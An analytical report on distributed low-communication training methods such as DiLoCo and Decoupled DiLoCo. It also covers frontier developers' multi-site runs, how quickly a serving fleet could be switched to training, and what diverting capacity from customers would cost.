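Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023. All sites start from the same weights. Each site then trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. These inner steps work like ordinary training.

After H steps the copies have drifted apart, and an outer step brings them back together. Call the shared starting weights θ₀ and the weights that site m has reached θₘ. With M sites, the average movement is

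**Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ₀ − θₘ)**

Δ is called the outer gradient, because the method treats this movement as if it were a gradient. It does not simply move the shared weights to the average of the copies. It also keeps a running record, v, of the direction in which earlier outer steps went, which is called momentum. Leaving out a refinement named after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, the outer step is

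**new v = μ × old v + Δ**

**new θ = θ₀ − η × new v**

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) uses a μ of 0.9 and an η of 0.8. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, four sites move it to 0.96, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.92, and the old v is 0.04. The average movement is 0.05, the new v is 0.086, and the weight becomes about 0.931. Plain averaging would have given 0.95. The inventors of DiLoCo got much better models with momentum than with plain averaging.

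The sites now communicate once every H steps instead of at every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. The loss occurs because each site trains its own copy of the model between exchanges without the other sites' updates, so the result is not mathematically the same as that of ordinary training.

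### Fragments and 4-bit updates

DiLoCo reduces the average traffic but not the peak. At each outer step, every site has to send an update for the whole model at once, and the chips sit idle until the exchange is over.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and H = 24, each site exchanges one fragment per step and the whole model every 24 steps. Each site keeps training while a fragment is in transit and applies the result a few steps later. The method also rounds each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits.

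For the trillion-weight model with 10-second steps, the average flow becomes

**10¹² weights × 4 bits ÷ (24 × 10 seconds) ≈ 17 Gb/s**

That is about a hundredth of the 1.6 Tb/s that ordinary training needs, because the sites exchange each weight a 24th as often and use a quarter as many bits to send it. If eight sites pass their updates around a ring, each link carries 1.75 times as much, or about 29 Gb/s. Even Epoch AI's model with 72 trillion weights would need only about 2.5 Tb/s between neighboring sites, which four channels on one fiber can carry.

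Four bits per number seems to be close to the lower limit. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's engineers tested shorter numbers on a model with 2 billion weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by 0.09%, while going to 2 bits raised it by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%.

Delay also has a limit. Streaming DiLoCo works almost as well when updates arrive up to about five steps late, but longer delays do more harm because the copy has changed in the meantime. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by alternating between two versions of the model, so that one can be in transit while the chips train the other. It had the lowest error of the methods that communicate while the chips compute, but the tests covered only models of up to 0.5 billion weights on up to 16 groups of chips.

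### Decoupled DiLoCo

With Streaming DiLoCo, if one site fails or slows down, the others still have to wait for it at the next exchange. In April 2026 Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, which removes this wait.

The system consists of learners and a synchronizer. A learner is a group of chips that holds a full copy of the model and trains it independently. A data center can hold one or more learners. The synchronizer keeps the shared version of the weights and performs the outer steps. This takes little arithmetic, so the synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

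A cycle for one fragment goes like this:

1. Each learner trains without pause and reports after every step how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received that fragment.
2. When the fragment's turn comes, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. This number is the quorum, and in most of Google's experiments it was one.
3. The synchronizer then waits a little longer for others, for a period called the grace window.
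4. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their versions and takes the outer step.
5. It sends the new fragment to all connected learners, which overwrite their own version and carry on.

The grace window adds no training time because it uses only spare time. If the result may arrive two steps late and each step lasts 10 seconds, the synchronizer has 20 seconds to deliver it. If reaching the quorum takes 3 seconds and exchanging the fragment takes 5, 12 seconds remain, and the grace window can use most of them.

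The synchronizer gives more weight to learners that have done more work, multiplying each one's tokens by its tokens per step. If one learner processes 100 million tokens in 20 steps and another processes 50 million in the same number of steps, the first gets four times the weight.

Google's engineers also had to change how the synchronizer averages the learners' updates. They found that the updates point in nearly unrelated directions, so they largely cancel out when averaged. The average of M updates is about 1/√M as long as a single update, or a quarter as long with 16 learners. The synchronizer therefore averages the updates' directions and lengths separately, then multiplies the two results. With 16 learners, this change raised a small model's average score on image-understanding tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

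### The run across four US regions

Google tested the method over real distances by training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives the bandwidth between them as 2 to 5 Gb/s, which existing connections between data centers can usually supply.

The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, because each exchange fitted within a single training step. Ordinary training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower or worse, because a full set of 16-bit updates for this model is 192 gigabits and takes 38 to 96 seconds to send.

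Google's engineers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. It does show that low-communication training works over modest links between real, distant sites. The published results for this run cover its speed but not the finished model's quality, for which the evidence comes from other experiments.

### Failures and mixed chips

In Google's simulations of 1.2 million chips, dividing the run among eight learners raised goodput from 58% to 88%, and 16 learners raised it to 93%. A failure interrupts only the learner it occurs in, so a system with eight learners loses about the same share of its work to failures as a single run with an eighth of the chips. Douillard's announcement compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for a single run that cannot drop its failed chips. The fairer comparison is with 58%, which still implies about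 50% more useful work from the same chips.

Google simulated failures on the scale of a million chips, but trained the models on thousands. It did this by dropping part of the training batch according to a computer-generated schedule. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens under these conditions, scored 69.8 on average in text tests, compared with 70.1 for an ordinary run without failures. In image tests, the two scored 58.6 and 58.7.

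Mixing chip types is a good test of the grace window because the learners run at different speeds. Google ran four learners on TPU v6e chips and four on the older v5p. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and Google then added another 10% of variation in speed.

| Rule for the synchronizer | Goodput | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
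| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, no chip was idle, but the model was clearly worse because the synchronizer often updated the shared weights from a single learner. With the window, the mixed system matched the version that waited for every learner.

Larger speed differences cause more trouble. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) ran five groups of chips, the slowest of which took ten times as long per step as the fastest. By the time the two slowest groups delivered an update, the shared model had changed 14 to 17 times on average. The researchers reduced the harm by comparing each part of a late update with the current direction of training and correcting the parts that conflicted, but they showed this only in tiny models. A fleet operator can more simply put more chips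 into the learners that use older ones, until all learners take about the same time per step.

### Training on borrowed capacity

One Google experiment comes close to using a serving fleet as reserve training capacity. People use AI services less at night, which leaves some serving chips underused. Google's engineers simulated a training run that gains learners when these chips are free and loses them when users return.

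Researchers trained a model with 2 billion weights on 128 billion tokens. Four learners were always available, and extra learners joined and left in a day-night pattern. The extra learners brought the total to 5, 6, 8 or 16, depending on the run, which added 25%, 50%, 100% or 300% more computing power. Every run used the same total amount of computation, and the extra learners were present for half of it. Even unlimited extra capacity could only have eliminated the time spent on that half, so no run could take less than half the time needed with four learners alone.

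For comparison, the engineers modeled ordinary training with the same pattern of extra chips. Ordinary training has to stop and send the full model to new chips each time they join, and the exchange at every step then has to reach more distant chips.

| Extra capacity | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | With no overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
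| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.625 |

The times in the last column are calculated. With 300% more capacity, half of the work goes four times as fast, so the time is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. Ordinary training slowed down when a little capacity was added and sped up only when capacity quadrupled. Decoupled DiLoCo sped up as much as possible in every case. Its times match the calculated ones so exactly that they may have been derived from the schedule of learners rather than measured.

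Adding 300% more learners left quality almost unchanged. The average text score went from 60.6 to 60.7, and the image score from 46.2 to 46.1.

In a second version, the engineers kept the number of steps fixed and used the extra learners to process more data, which improved the model only slightly. With 300% more capacity for half of the steps, the run used 2.5 times as much computation, and the model's prediction error fell by 1.3%. Text scores hardly changed at any level of extra capacity. Borrowed chips seem more useful for finishing a planned run early than for improving a small model within a fixed number of steps.

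A much larger model would make it harder for new learners to join a run. A new learner needs a recent copy of the weights and optimizer state, which together contain three numbers per weight. At 16 bits per number, the copy for a trillion-weight model is 48 terabits. Google's system allows 24 steps for the transfer, or 240 seconds with 10-second steps, so the link has to carry 200 Gb/s, 12 times the rate needed for training. Data centers with one good fiber channel could handle that. A site with only 17 Gb/s could take part in the run but would need about 47 minutes to join it.

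### What training needs from the fiber

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, asks how reliable a long-distance link has to be for training. Telecommunications companies design their links to deliver almost error-free data 99.999% of the time. Training already tolerates noisy updates, so it might work over less reliable links.

Reddy simulated four sites that send updates to a central hub over 1,000 kilometers of fiber. On a small task, the model did well with 5 bits per value and could miss 2% of the exchanges. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 let one channel carry three times as many values per second. Relaxing the reliability requirement added only 6%.

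At the speeds Reddy calculated, one channel would carry an update of a trillion weights in about 6 seconds at 5 bits per weight, or about 19 seconds at 16 bits. Both times are short compared with a 240-second round of exchanges, so a better link design would make little difference to DiLoCo for large data centers with their own fiber.

The simulation also showed two ways a run can go wrong. The first is errors in the shared scale that Reddy's format stores for each block of 32 values. In one run of a language model, an error in one of every million scale bits ended the training. The second is small rounding errors, which can accumulate at the sites. Compared with a perfect link, a 4-bit format raised the model's prediction error by 1.8% after 40 rounds and by 86% after 640. The increase disappeared when the hub updated its own weights with the same rounded values that it sent to the sites.

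The study has severe limits. Its 5-bit requirement comes from a network with only 22,000 weights. Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million weights from scratch, but only briefly. Even 1-bit updates were enough during that early phase, which conflicts with Google's result for a longer run of a larger model. Reddy concludes that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits and that nobody has yet measured it for a language model late in training.

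### What the large developers have done

Google has trained single frontier models at more than one site since at least 2023. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He did not say how many sites there were. For Gemini 2.5, Google split each batch of training data among several nearby buildings. Epoch AI guesses there were two to four.

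Google did this with ordinary data parallelism, exchanging updates at every step, rather than with DiLoCo. Nvidia has tested the same approach over a longer distance, training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In 2025 Nvidia added support for such runs to NeMo, its software for training large models.

The evidence about OpenAI and Microsoft is less direct. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, but its staff did not say how far apart they were. Microsoft plans a network for training across several of its cloud regions. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, points out that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies, and infers that Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across data centers. In 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote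 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to extend training from one site to several campuses.

Contracts and plans do not show that a company has trained a model this way, and it could also use the fiber to move data or serve users. But Google's experience shows that a frontier developer can train a single model at more than one site. It is still unclear how many sites a developer can use, how far apart they can be, and whether DiLoCo is good enough for such a run.

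### The largest open runs

Small companies and volunteers have done the most advanced public work on low-communication training. Their scattered machines communicate over the ordinary internet, where a home connection may send only 60 megabits per second.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. The open runs that Epoch AI counted by the end of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a thousand times less than Grok 4. Covenant AI was then training a model with 72 billion weights, and its developers described the result in a 2026 paper.

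These runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends continued, these runs would match the largest in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen in the 2020s, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

Unlike the groups behind the open runs, a company with a serving fleet already has the chips, in a modest number of large data centers with fast links. It lacks only proof that the method works at full size. The open runs succeeded under worse conditions in nearly every respect, which is encouraging for the fleet owner, and their small size is only weak evidence against the method.

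Prime Intellect has also run reinforcement learning across scattered sites. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 machines, most of which generated attempts at tasks. Those machines could use a version of the model a few steps out of date, and together they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights.

### From 9 billion weights to the frontier

In its main comparisons, Google trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights by both methods, using eight learners.

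| Weights | Text tests: ordinary | Text tests: DiLoCo | Image tests: ordinary | Image tests: DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The largest of these models was trained on 141 billion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Grok 4's training took more than 60,000 times as much, and about 17,000 times as much as the 5-billion-weight model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Any claim about a frontier run across scattered sites therefore depends on extrapolation.

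There is some reason for optimism about the method, because Google's engineers found that it improves relative to ordinary training as models and datasets grow. In text tests, a model with 2 billion weights trained this way scored slightly below an ordinarily trained one after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). They report that this agrees with 2025 work by Charles and colleagues on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's results improve predictably with scale.

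The same work suggests a cost that grows with the number of sites. From its results, Epoch AI calculated that going from one group of chips to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so the run needs 1.5 times as much to do equally well. If every further multiplication by eight costs another factor of 1.5, the loss grows slowly:

| Equal sites | Extra compute needed | Worth this many single sites |
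|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 times | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 5.3 |
| 23 | 1.8 times | 12 |
| 64 | 2.25 times | 28 |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 1,700 |

The last rows extrapolate far beyond a result from small models and few groups. Google's tests found little change in quality between 2 and 8 learners and a slight decline at 16. But for the few dozen large data centers that make up most of a big fleet, pooling would still be well worthwhile even with this penalty.

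Google's comparisons are too coarse to rule out a penalty, although they seem to show none. When the engineers gave the smallest model ten times as much data, its text score rose by 6.7 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as much compute would add only a little over one point. Several differences between the two methods are nearly that large, in both directions, and DiLoCo scored lower on image tests at all three model sizes.

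Acker and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained a model with 550 million weights on eight chips, with 100 inner steps between exchanges. After pre-training, the DiLoCo model did moderately worse than the ordinary one, scoring 0.179 against 0.207 on a general test. The gap grew much wider after further training for conversation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the ordinary model got 33% right and the DiLoCo model 25%, no better than guessing. Switching to ordinary training after pre-training did not help. The researchers suspect that the copies had drifted apart in ways that later training could not repair.

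Google's engineers answered this with their 5-billion-weight model. After post-training, the DiLoCo version scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, against 23.8 for the ordinary version. The two were about equal on programming and on a multilingual test, but the DiLoCo version scored lower on a harder version of MMLU, at 18.6 against 21.4. The engineers argue that the model of Acker and colleagues was already worse before its further training began, which is plausible because that smaller model exchanged updates much less often. The results also mean that distributed runs should be judged after post-training as well as after pre-training.

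### A test that would settle it

A large developer could settle most of this in a few weeks by training the same model twice on the same data, once at a single site and once on eight learners at distant sites. Each run would use about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over 300 times the compute of Google's longest 5-billion-weight run but only a fiftieth of Grok 4's. On 100,000 H100e, less than 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026, each run would take about three days at 40% utilization.

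Prediction error is a better measure than test scores for comparing distributed and single-site training. A few smaller single-site runs would show how the error falls as compute rises, and the developer could then estimate how much single-site compute would match the distributed model's error. Both models should then go through the same post-training. Repeating the distributed run with 16 and 32 learners would show how quickly the penalty grows with the number of learners.

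If training a model across eight sites takes only 20% more compute than training it at one, distance barely reduces the reserve. If it takes three times as much, the eight sites together do the work of fewer than three, and a developer would do better to train at its largest site and leave the others to serve users.

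## How quickly a serving fleet could be switched to training

A large training job can start within minutes once its chips, software and data are ready. Most of the time needed to switch a fleet is spent gaining control of the chips before the job starts and fixing faults afterward.

The time needed to switch a serving fleet to training depends on who controls the fleet and how uniform it is. A company that had rehearsed the switch on its own uniform fleet could probably take the first training step within a day or two and reach steady goodput in one to three weeks. Combining mixed sites would likely take one to three months. An outsider that first had to gain control of the chips would likely need three to six months, or longer if the owner resisted. Nobody has published timings for a complete switch, so these estimates are inferred from measurements of its parts.

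| Step | Rehearsed company, uniform fleet | Company combining mixed sites | Outsider | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the right to use the chips | Hours | Days to weeks | One to several months | Some contracts; the rest inferred |
| Clearing out users | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Hours to days | Inferred |
| Installing software and moving data | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks | Weeks | Partly calculated |
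| Testing chips and networks | About a day | Weeks | Weeks | Inferred |
| Starting the job | 5 to 15 minutes | 5 to 15 minutes per site | 5 to 15 minutes per site | Measured on up to 98,000 GPUs |
| Reaching steady goodput | One to three weeks | One to two months | One to two months | Inferred from a few runs |

Some of these steps can overlap. The times assume the company already has a tested training recipe. Without one, it would need trial runs first, which took OpenAI about a year before GPT-4.5.

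### Who can give the order

A company that rents a cluster usually decides what runs on it, so renting chips need not slow a switch to training. The exception is the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI points out that the two developers may be unable to move those chips to research.

The chips on which cloud partners serve Anthropic's models made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, but a larger part of its serving fleet. Epoch AI estimates that sales through these partners brought in 20% to 25% of the revenue from serving Anthropic's models. If chips were divided in roughly the same way as revenue, Anthropic could not have redirected that share of its serving fleet without its partners' agreement. Estimates of OpenAI's fleet, by contrast, already leave out the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models.

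A contract can also keep the owner from using its own chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings about the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Under the terms Anthropic filed in October 2026, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but it can't give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If SpaceX had decided in early December 2026 to take the chips back, it would have had to wait until about April 2027 for the first of them, unless Anthropic agreed to an earlier date.

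### Clearing out users

To free a group of serving chips, an operator stops sending them new requests and lets them finish the answers in progress. That should take minutes for ordinary chat. Agents can work for hours, but their work is split into many requests, so an operator can move them to other chips between requests.

Moving users takes longer than refusing them, because the replacement chips have to be ready first. Cowen and colleagues describe this at Modal, which cannot release a server until its customers' programs are running elsewhere. Servers waiting to be released account for at least a tenth of the idle time on Modal's larger chips.

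Customers who have built products on a model expect much more warning. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reports that xAI, now SpaceXAI, announced the retirement of several Grok models the night before the Anthropic deal became public. Customers had about ten days' notice, and one complained that they had just paid to move to one of the models being retired. Willison asks whether those models ran at Colossus 1, but xAI did not say.

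### Software, data and start-up

The best public measurements of start-up times are in *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025). It covers more than 28,000 jobs run over a week on a cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes from submission to the start of training, and the slowest took 15 minutes or more. *BootSeer* also gives timings for the main stages of two larger jobs.

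| Stage | Language model, 11,520 GPUs | Model for text and images, 384 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the programs | 21 s | 10 s |
| Setting up the model and connections | 41 s | 22 s |
| Loading the saved model | 3 min 13 s | 10 min 12 s |
| Preparing the data | 18.5 s | 5 min 17 s |
| Total | 4 min 34 s | 16 min 1 s |

The smaller job took over three times as long, because it had a bigger saved model and more complicated data to load.

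Start-up gets slower on very large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that opening the connections between GPUs at Meta took 17 seconds on a cluster of 16,000 and about 200 seconds on one of 98,000. Obtaining the servers from Meta's internal cloud could take another five minutes. The first training step took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Restarting the whole job with spare servers standing by took up to ten minutes.

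Moving the training data to a new site also takes little time if the site has good fiber. A text dataset of 30 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes per token, is 120 terabytes. One 800 Gb/s channel carries that in 20 minutes, while a 10 Gb/s connection needs 27 hours. Training can begin before all of it arrives, since each step uses only a small part of the data. Images and video take up far more space and could add days at a poorly connected site.

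These times apply to companies whose training software already works on the chips in their serving fleet. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from three makers, so it has such software for all of them. A company that had used a type of chip only for serving would first have to adapt its training software to it, which could take weeks or months.

### From the first step to steady goodput

New large training jobs often stop and have to be restarted. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. At six to seven minutes each, start-ups alone would have taken about an eighth of that time.

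Meta's experience shows how far testing and repair can improve reliability. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, the same rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes at that size, a failure rate per chip almost three times that of the recurring job. With ten minutes lost to each interruption, only 44% of the larger cluster's time remains for training.

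Meta raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that can fail and restart separately, like the learners in Decoupled DiLoCo. This cuts the average stall from ten minutes to three. Unlike DiLoCo, the method still exchanges updates at every step. Meta measured the shorter stalls on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on model quality with only 256.

A fleet-sized run needs some way to keep training through failures. With a million GPUs, a failure would occur about every two minutes, so a job that took ten minutes to restart each time would never complete a step. *SPARe* (2026) describes one method, which gives groups of GPUs overlapping work so that the run can continue when some groups fail. In simulations of 600,000 H100s, it cut training time by 40% to 50% compared with older methods.

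Chips that miscalculate without stopping are harder to deal with. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, faulty numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. At the same rate, a million-GPU fleet would contain about 220 such servers. Users might never notice these servers, because an occasional wrong number does little harm to a single answer. In training, the error can spread to every copy of the model.

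Meta's engineers built a tool that runs identical training on many servers and compares the results. An operator could run such a test on the whole fleet at once, so a first pass might take about a day however large the fleet is. Faults that appear only occasionally would take longer to find, perhaps about three weeks, since Beam's goodput reached 92% only near the end of the three-week first phase of its training. A company that had rehearsed the switch should need less time, because it could test its serving racks regularly and remove the bad servers in advance.

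### Colossus 1 changes hands

The clearest recent case of a whole site changing users is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would have all of the site's capacity, over 220,000 GPUs, "within the month". SpaceX's filing describes a larger deal that also covers part of Colossus 2, for about 325,000 GPUs in all, with capacity "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The plan was therefore to hand over Colossus 1 in less than a month and all the GPUs in the larger deal within eight weeks of the announcement.

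Cape Fear Advisors calculates that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $1.68 billion a month from July to September. That is more than the $1.25 billion a month due for the original 325,000 GPUs, so SpaceX had probably delivered all of them by then.

Several things made this easier than a switch to training would be. SpaceX wanted the deal, and Elon Musk said the company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve its subscribers, and serving can begin on one group of chips while technicians prepare the next. An outsider that wanted to train on the whole site would need working links between all the racks and time to find faulty servers. Two to three months seems a reasonable estimate for that switch if the owner is willing.

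SpaceX had more time to deliver the 110,000 GPUs it agreed to rent to Google. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX disclosed the deal on June 5 and had until September 30, nearly four months, to deliver them. Some of the chips may not have been installed yet.

SpaceX told US securities regulators that if its agreements with Anthropic ended, it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make redeployment sound easy.

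### Why SpaceX had trouble combining its sites

Colossus 1 also suggests that sites with mixed hardware can be hard to combine. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays connecting the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Aging network equipment and different chip generations worsened the delays, and SpaceX rented the site out instead of continuing.

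The delays more likely came from the network equipment, or from software that exchanged data too often, than from the distance itself. Light covers 10 miles of fiber in about 80 microseconds, a negligible part of a training step that lasts seconds.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* gives more weight to the mix of chips. It cites an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset, which lists about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s at Colossus 1 and puts xAI's utilization at only 11%. The mix explains little of such a low figure, even though faster chips have to wait for slower ones. At 2.53 H100e for each GB200, the site had about 250,000 H100e, and it would have lost only 12% of that if every GB200 had worked at the speed of an H100. If the 11% is right, network trouble, failures and idle time must account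 for most of the rest.

SpaceX had strong engineers, full control of its sites and a strong incentive to make the combination work. Google's run across four US regions suggests that low-communication training might have avoided much of the trouble. But a company that had not prepared for it would have to adapt its software and test the result, so one to three months seems more realistic than weeks for mixed sites.

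### Training without removing the users

A company could avoid some of these steps by training on chips that continue to serve users. Google's experiment with borrowed capacity simulated training on chips that users leave idle at night. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, July 2026) studied a closer form of sharing, in which DiLoCo training and live requests use the same machine.

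Each exchange of updates took about eight seconds and used processors, network and storage that the serving software also needed. In one test, the 95th-percentile response time was 56% longer for requests that overlapped an exchange than for other requests. The researchers therefore let the scheduler choose when to exchange updates, provided that exchanges were 128 to 512 training steps apart. They also counted how many requests missed their time limit.

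The researchers compared each scheduling rule with exchanging updates the same number of times at random moments. This is a stricter test than a comparison with fixed intervals, because a rule can look good just by exchanging updates less often. Under steady traffic, a rule that weighed training progress against the load on the machine did no better than random timing, with 6.46% of requests late compared with 6.38%. Under irregular traffic, a rule that also forecast the number of requests reduced late responses from 6.54% to 5.09%, or about 60 fewer out of 4,300 in ten minutes. When the machine was overloaded, 36% to 37% of requests were late whichever rule was used.

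The experiment used only one server with eight GPUs, a model with 135 million weights, and replayed traffic instead of live customers. Exchanges could take longer for a large model. The comparison also covers only the timing of exchanges, not how much the training reduces serving capacity. Sharing chips may let a company start training earlier, but the training gets only the capacity that users leave unused, so a large run would still need most of the chips to itself.

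### How long the run itself takes

Even a rehearsed switch is short compared with most large runs. The run's length follows from the formula for its size:

**run time = run size ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)**

A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about the largest that the trend implies for the end of 2026, would take one million H100e 145 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Three million, roughly half of OpenAI's fleet at that time, would take 48 days, and six million would take 24. If switching the chips to training takes another two weeks, the totals are 159, 62 and 38 days, so going from three to six million chips saves about 40% of the total time instead of half. The real saving would be smaller still, because six million chips would be at many sites, and low-communication training across them would probably need more computation.

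For a very long run, a company may finish sooner by waiting. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Suppose a run would take T years on today's chips, and the company waits w years before starting it on the larger fleet it has by then. It finishes after

**w + T ÷ 4^w years**

This total is lowest if the company starts when the run would take 1 ÷ ln 4 years, or about 8.7 months. A run that is already shorter than that should start immediately.

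Berg and Ho's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take three million H100e about 5.3 years. If the company waited 17 months for more chips before starting, it would finish in 26 months, including the wait. If its training method let new chips join during the run, it could start at once and finish in about 18 months. Both shorter times depend on the company's computing capacity continuing to grow fourfold a year, which is uncertain after 2026.

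Better chips alone are a weak reason to delay a training run. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company with a fixed budget would gain from waiting only if its run would otherwise take more than 3.8 years.

Better methods can matter much more, because they sometimes bring a large saving all at once. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods of 2024 cut the pre-training a model needed by a factor of about ten. If a similar advance arrived two months from now and applied to the whole 145-day run, a company that waited for it would finish in about 75 days. But nobody can schedule such an advance, so a company in a hurry would probably start anyway and be ready to stop if something better appeared.

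### A public test of switching time

A developer could measure how long the switch takes by moving part of its fleet from serving to training and publishing the times. It might choose 50,000 H100e that had been serving users at one site for at least a month, and have an outside evaluator pick the starting time without warning. The training run should repeat one the developer has already done elsewhere, so that any difference in the results probably comes from the new site.

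The evaluator would record when the order to switch went out, when the last user's request finished and when the first training step ended. The most useful result would be the time until goodput stayed above 90% of a dedicated cluster's for a full day. The developer should also publish its utilization and the number of servers it removed, since it could speed up the switch by leaving out every doubtful chip.

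A ten-day test on 50,000 H100e would use 12 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $20 million to $25 million at 2026 rental prices. A second switch a few months later would show how much rehearsal helps, and a third could include a distant site with older chips. Timing the return to serving would also be useful, because a company that can restore service within an hour risks much less by attempting a switch.

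## What it costs to take capacity away from customers

A chip that switches from serving to training stops earning money from customers, but it costs the company almost as much as before. The net cost of a diversion is

**revenue lost during the run − serving costs saved + penalties and refunds + later revenue lost from customers who do not return − value of the new model**

Taking capacity away from customers saves a company little beyond items such as payment fees and customer support. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical 1 GW data center at $38 billion and its running costs at only $0.9 billion a year, and a training run still needs most of the electricity and staff those running costs pay for. Refunds can also add less to the total than they seem to. If a subscriber gets back the price of a month without service, that refund is the same money as the lost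 revenue and should be counted only once.

The revenue the company loses depends on which chips it withdraws. Average revenue per chip is the company's revenue divided by the number of chips that serve users. Marginal revenue is the revenue the company would lose by withdrawing one more chip. The two can differ greatly because some chips serve paying customers all day, while others are half idle or serve people who pay nothing.

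### OpenAI's lost sales and the price of renting

OpenAI's annualized revenue, which extends recent sales to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That is about $137 million a day, so 100 days without any service would cost OpenAI about $13.7 billion in sales. Halving service for the same 100 days would cost about $6.9 billion if revenue fell in proportion.

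These sums may be somewhat high because customers might not have used as much as OpenAI projected. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products.

If half of OpenAI's fleet still serves users, as it did in 2025, that half is roughly 3 million H100e, and each H100e brings in about $1.90 an hour on average. This figure excludes both the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models and the chips that serve those customers, so those sales do not distort it.

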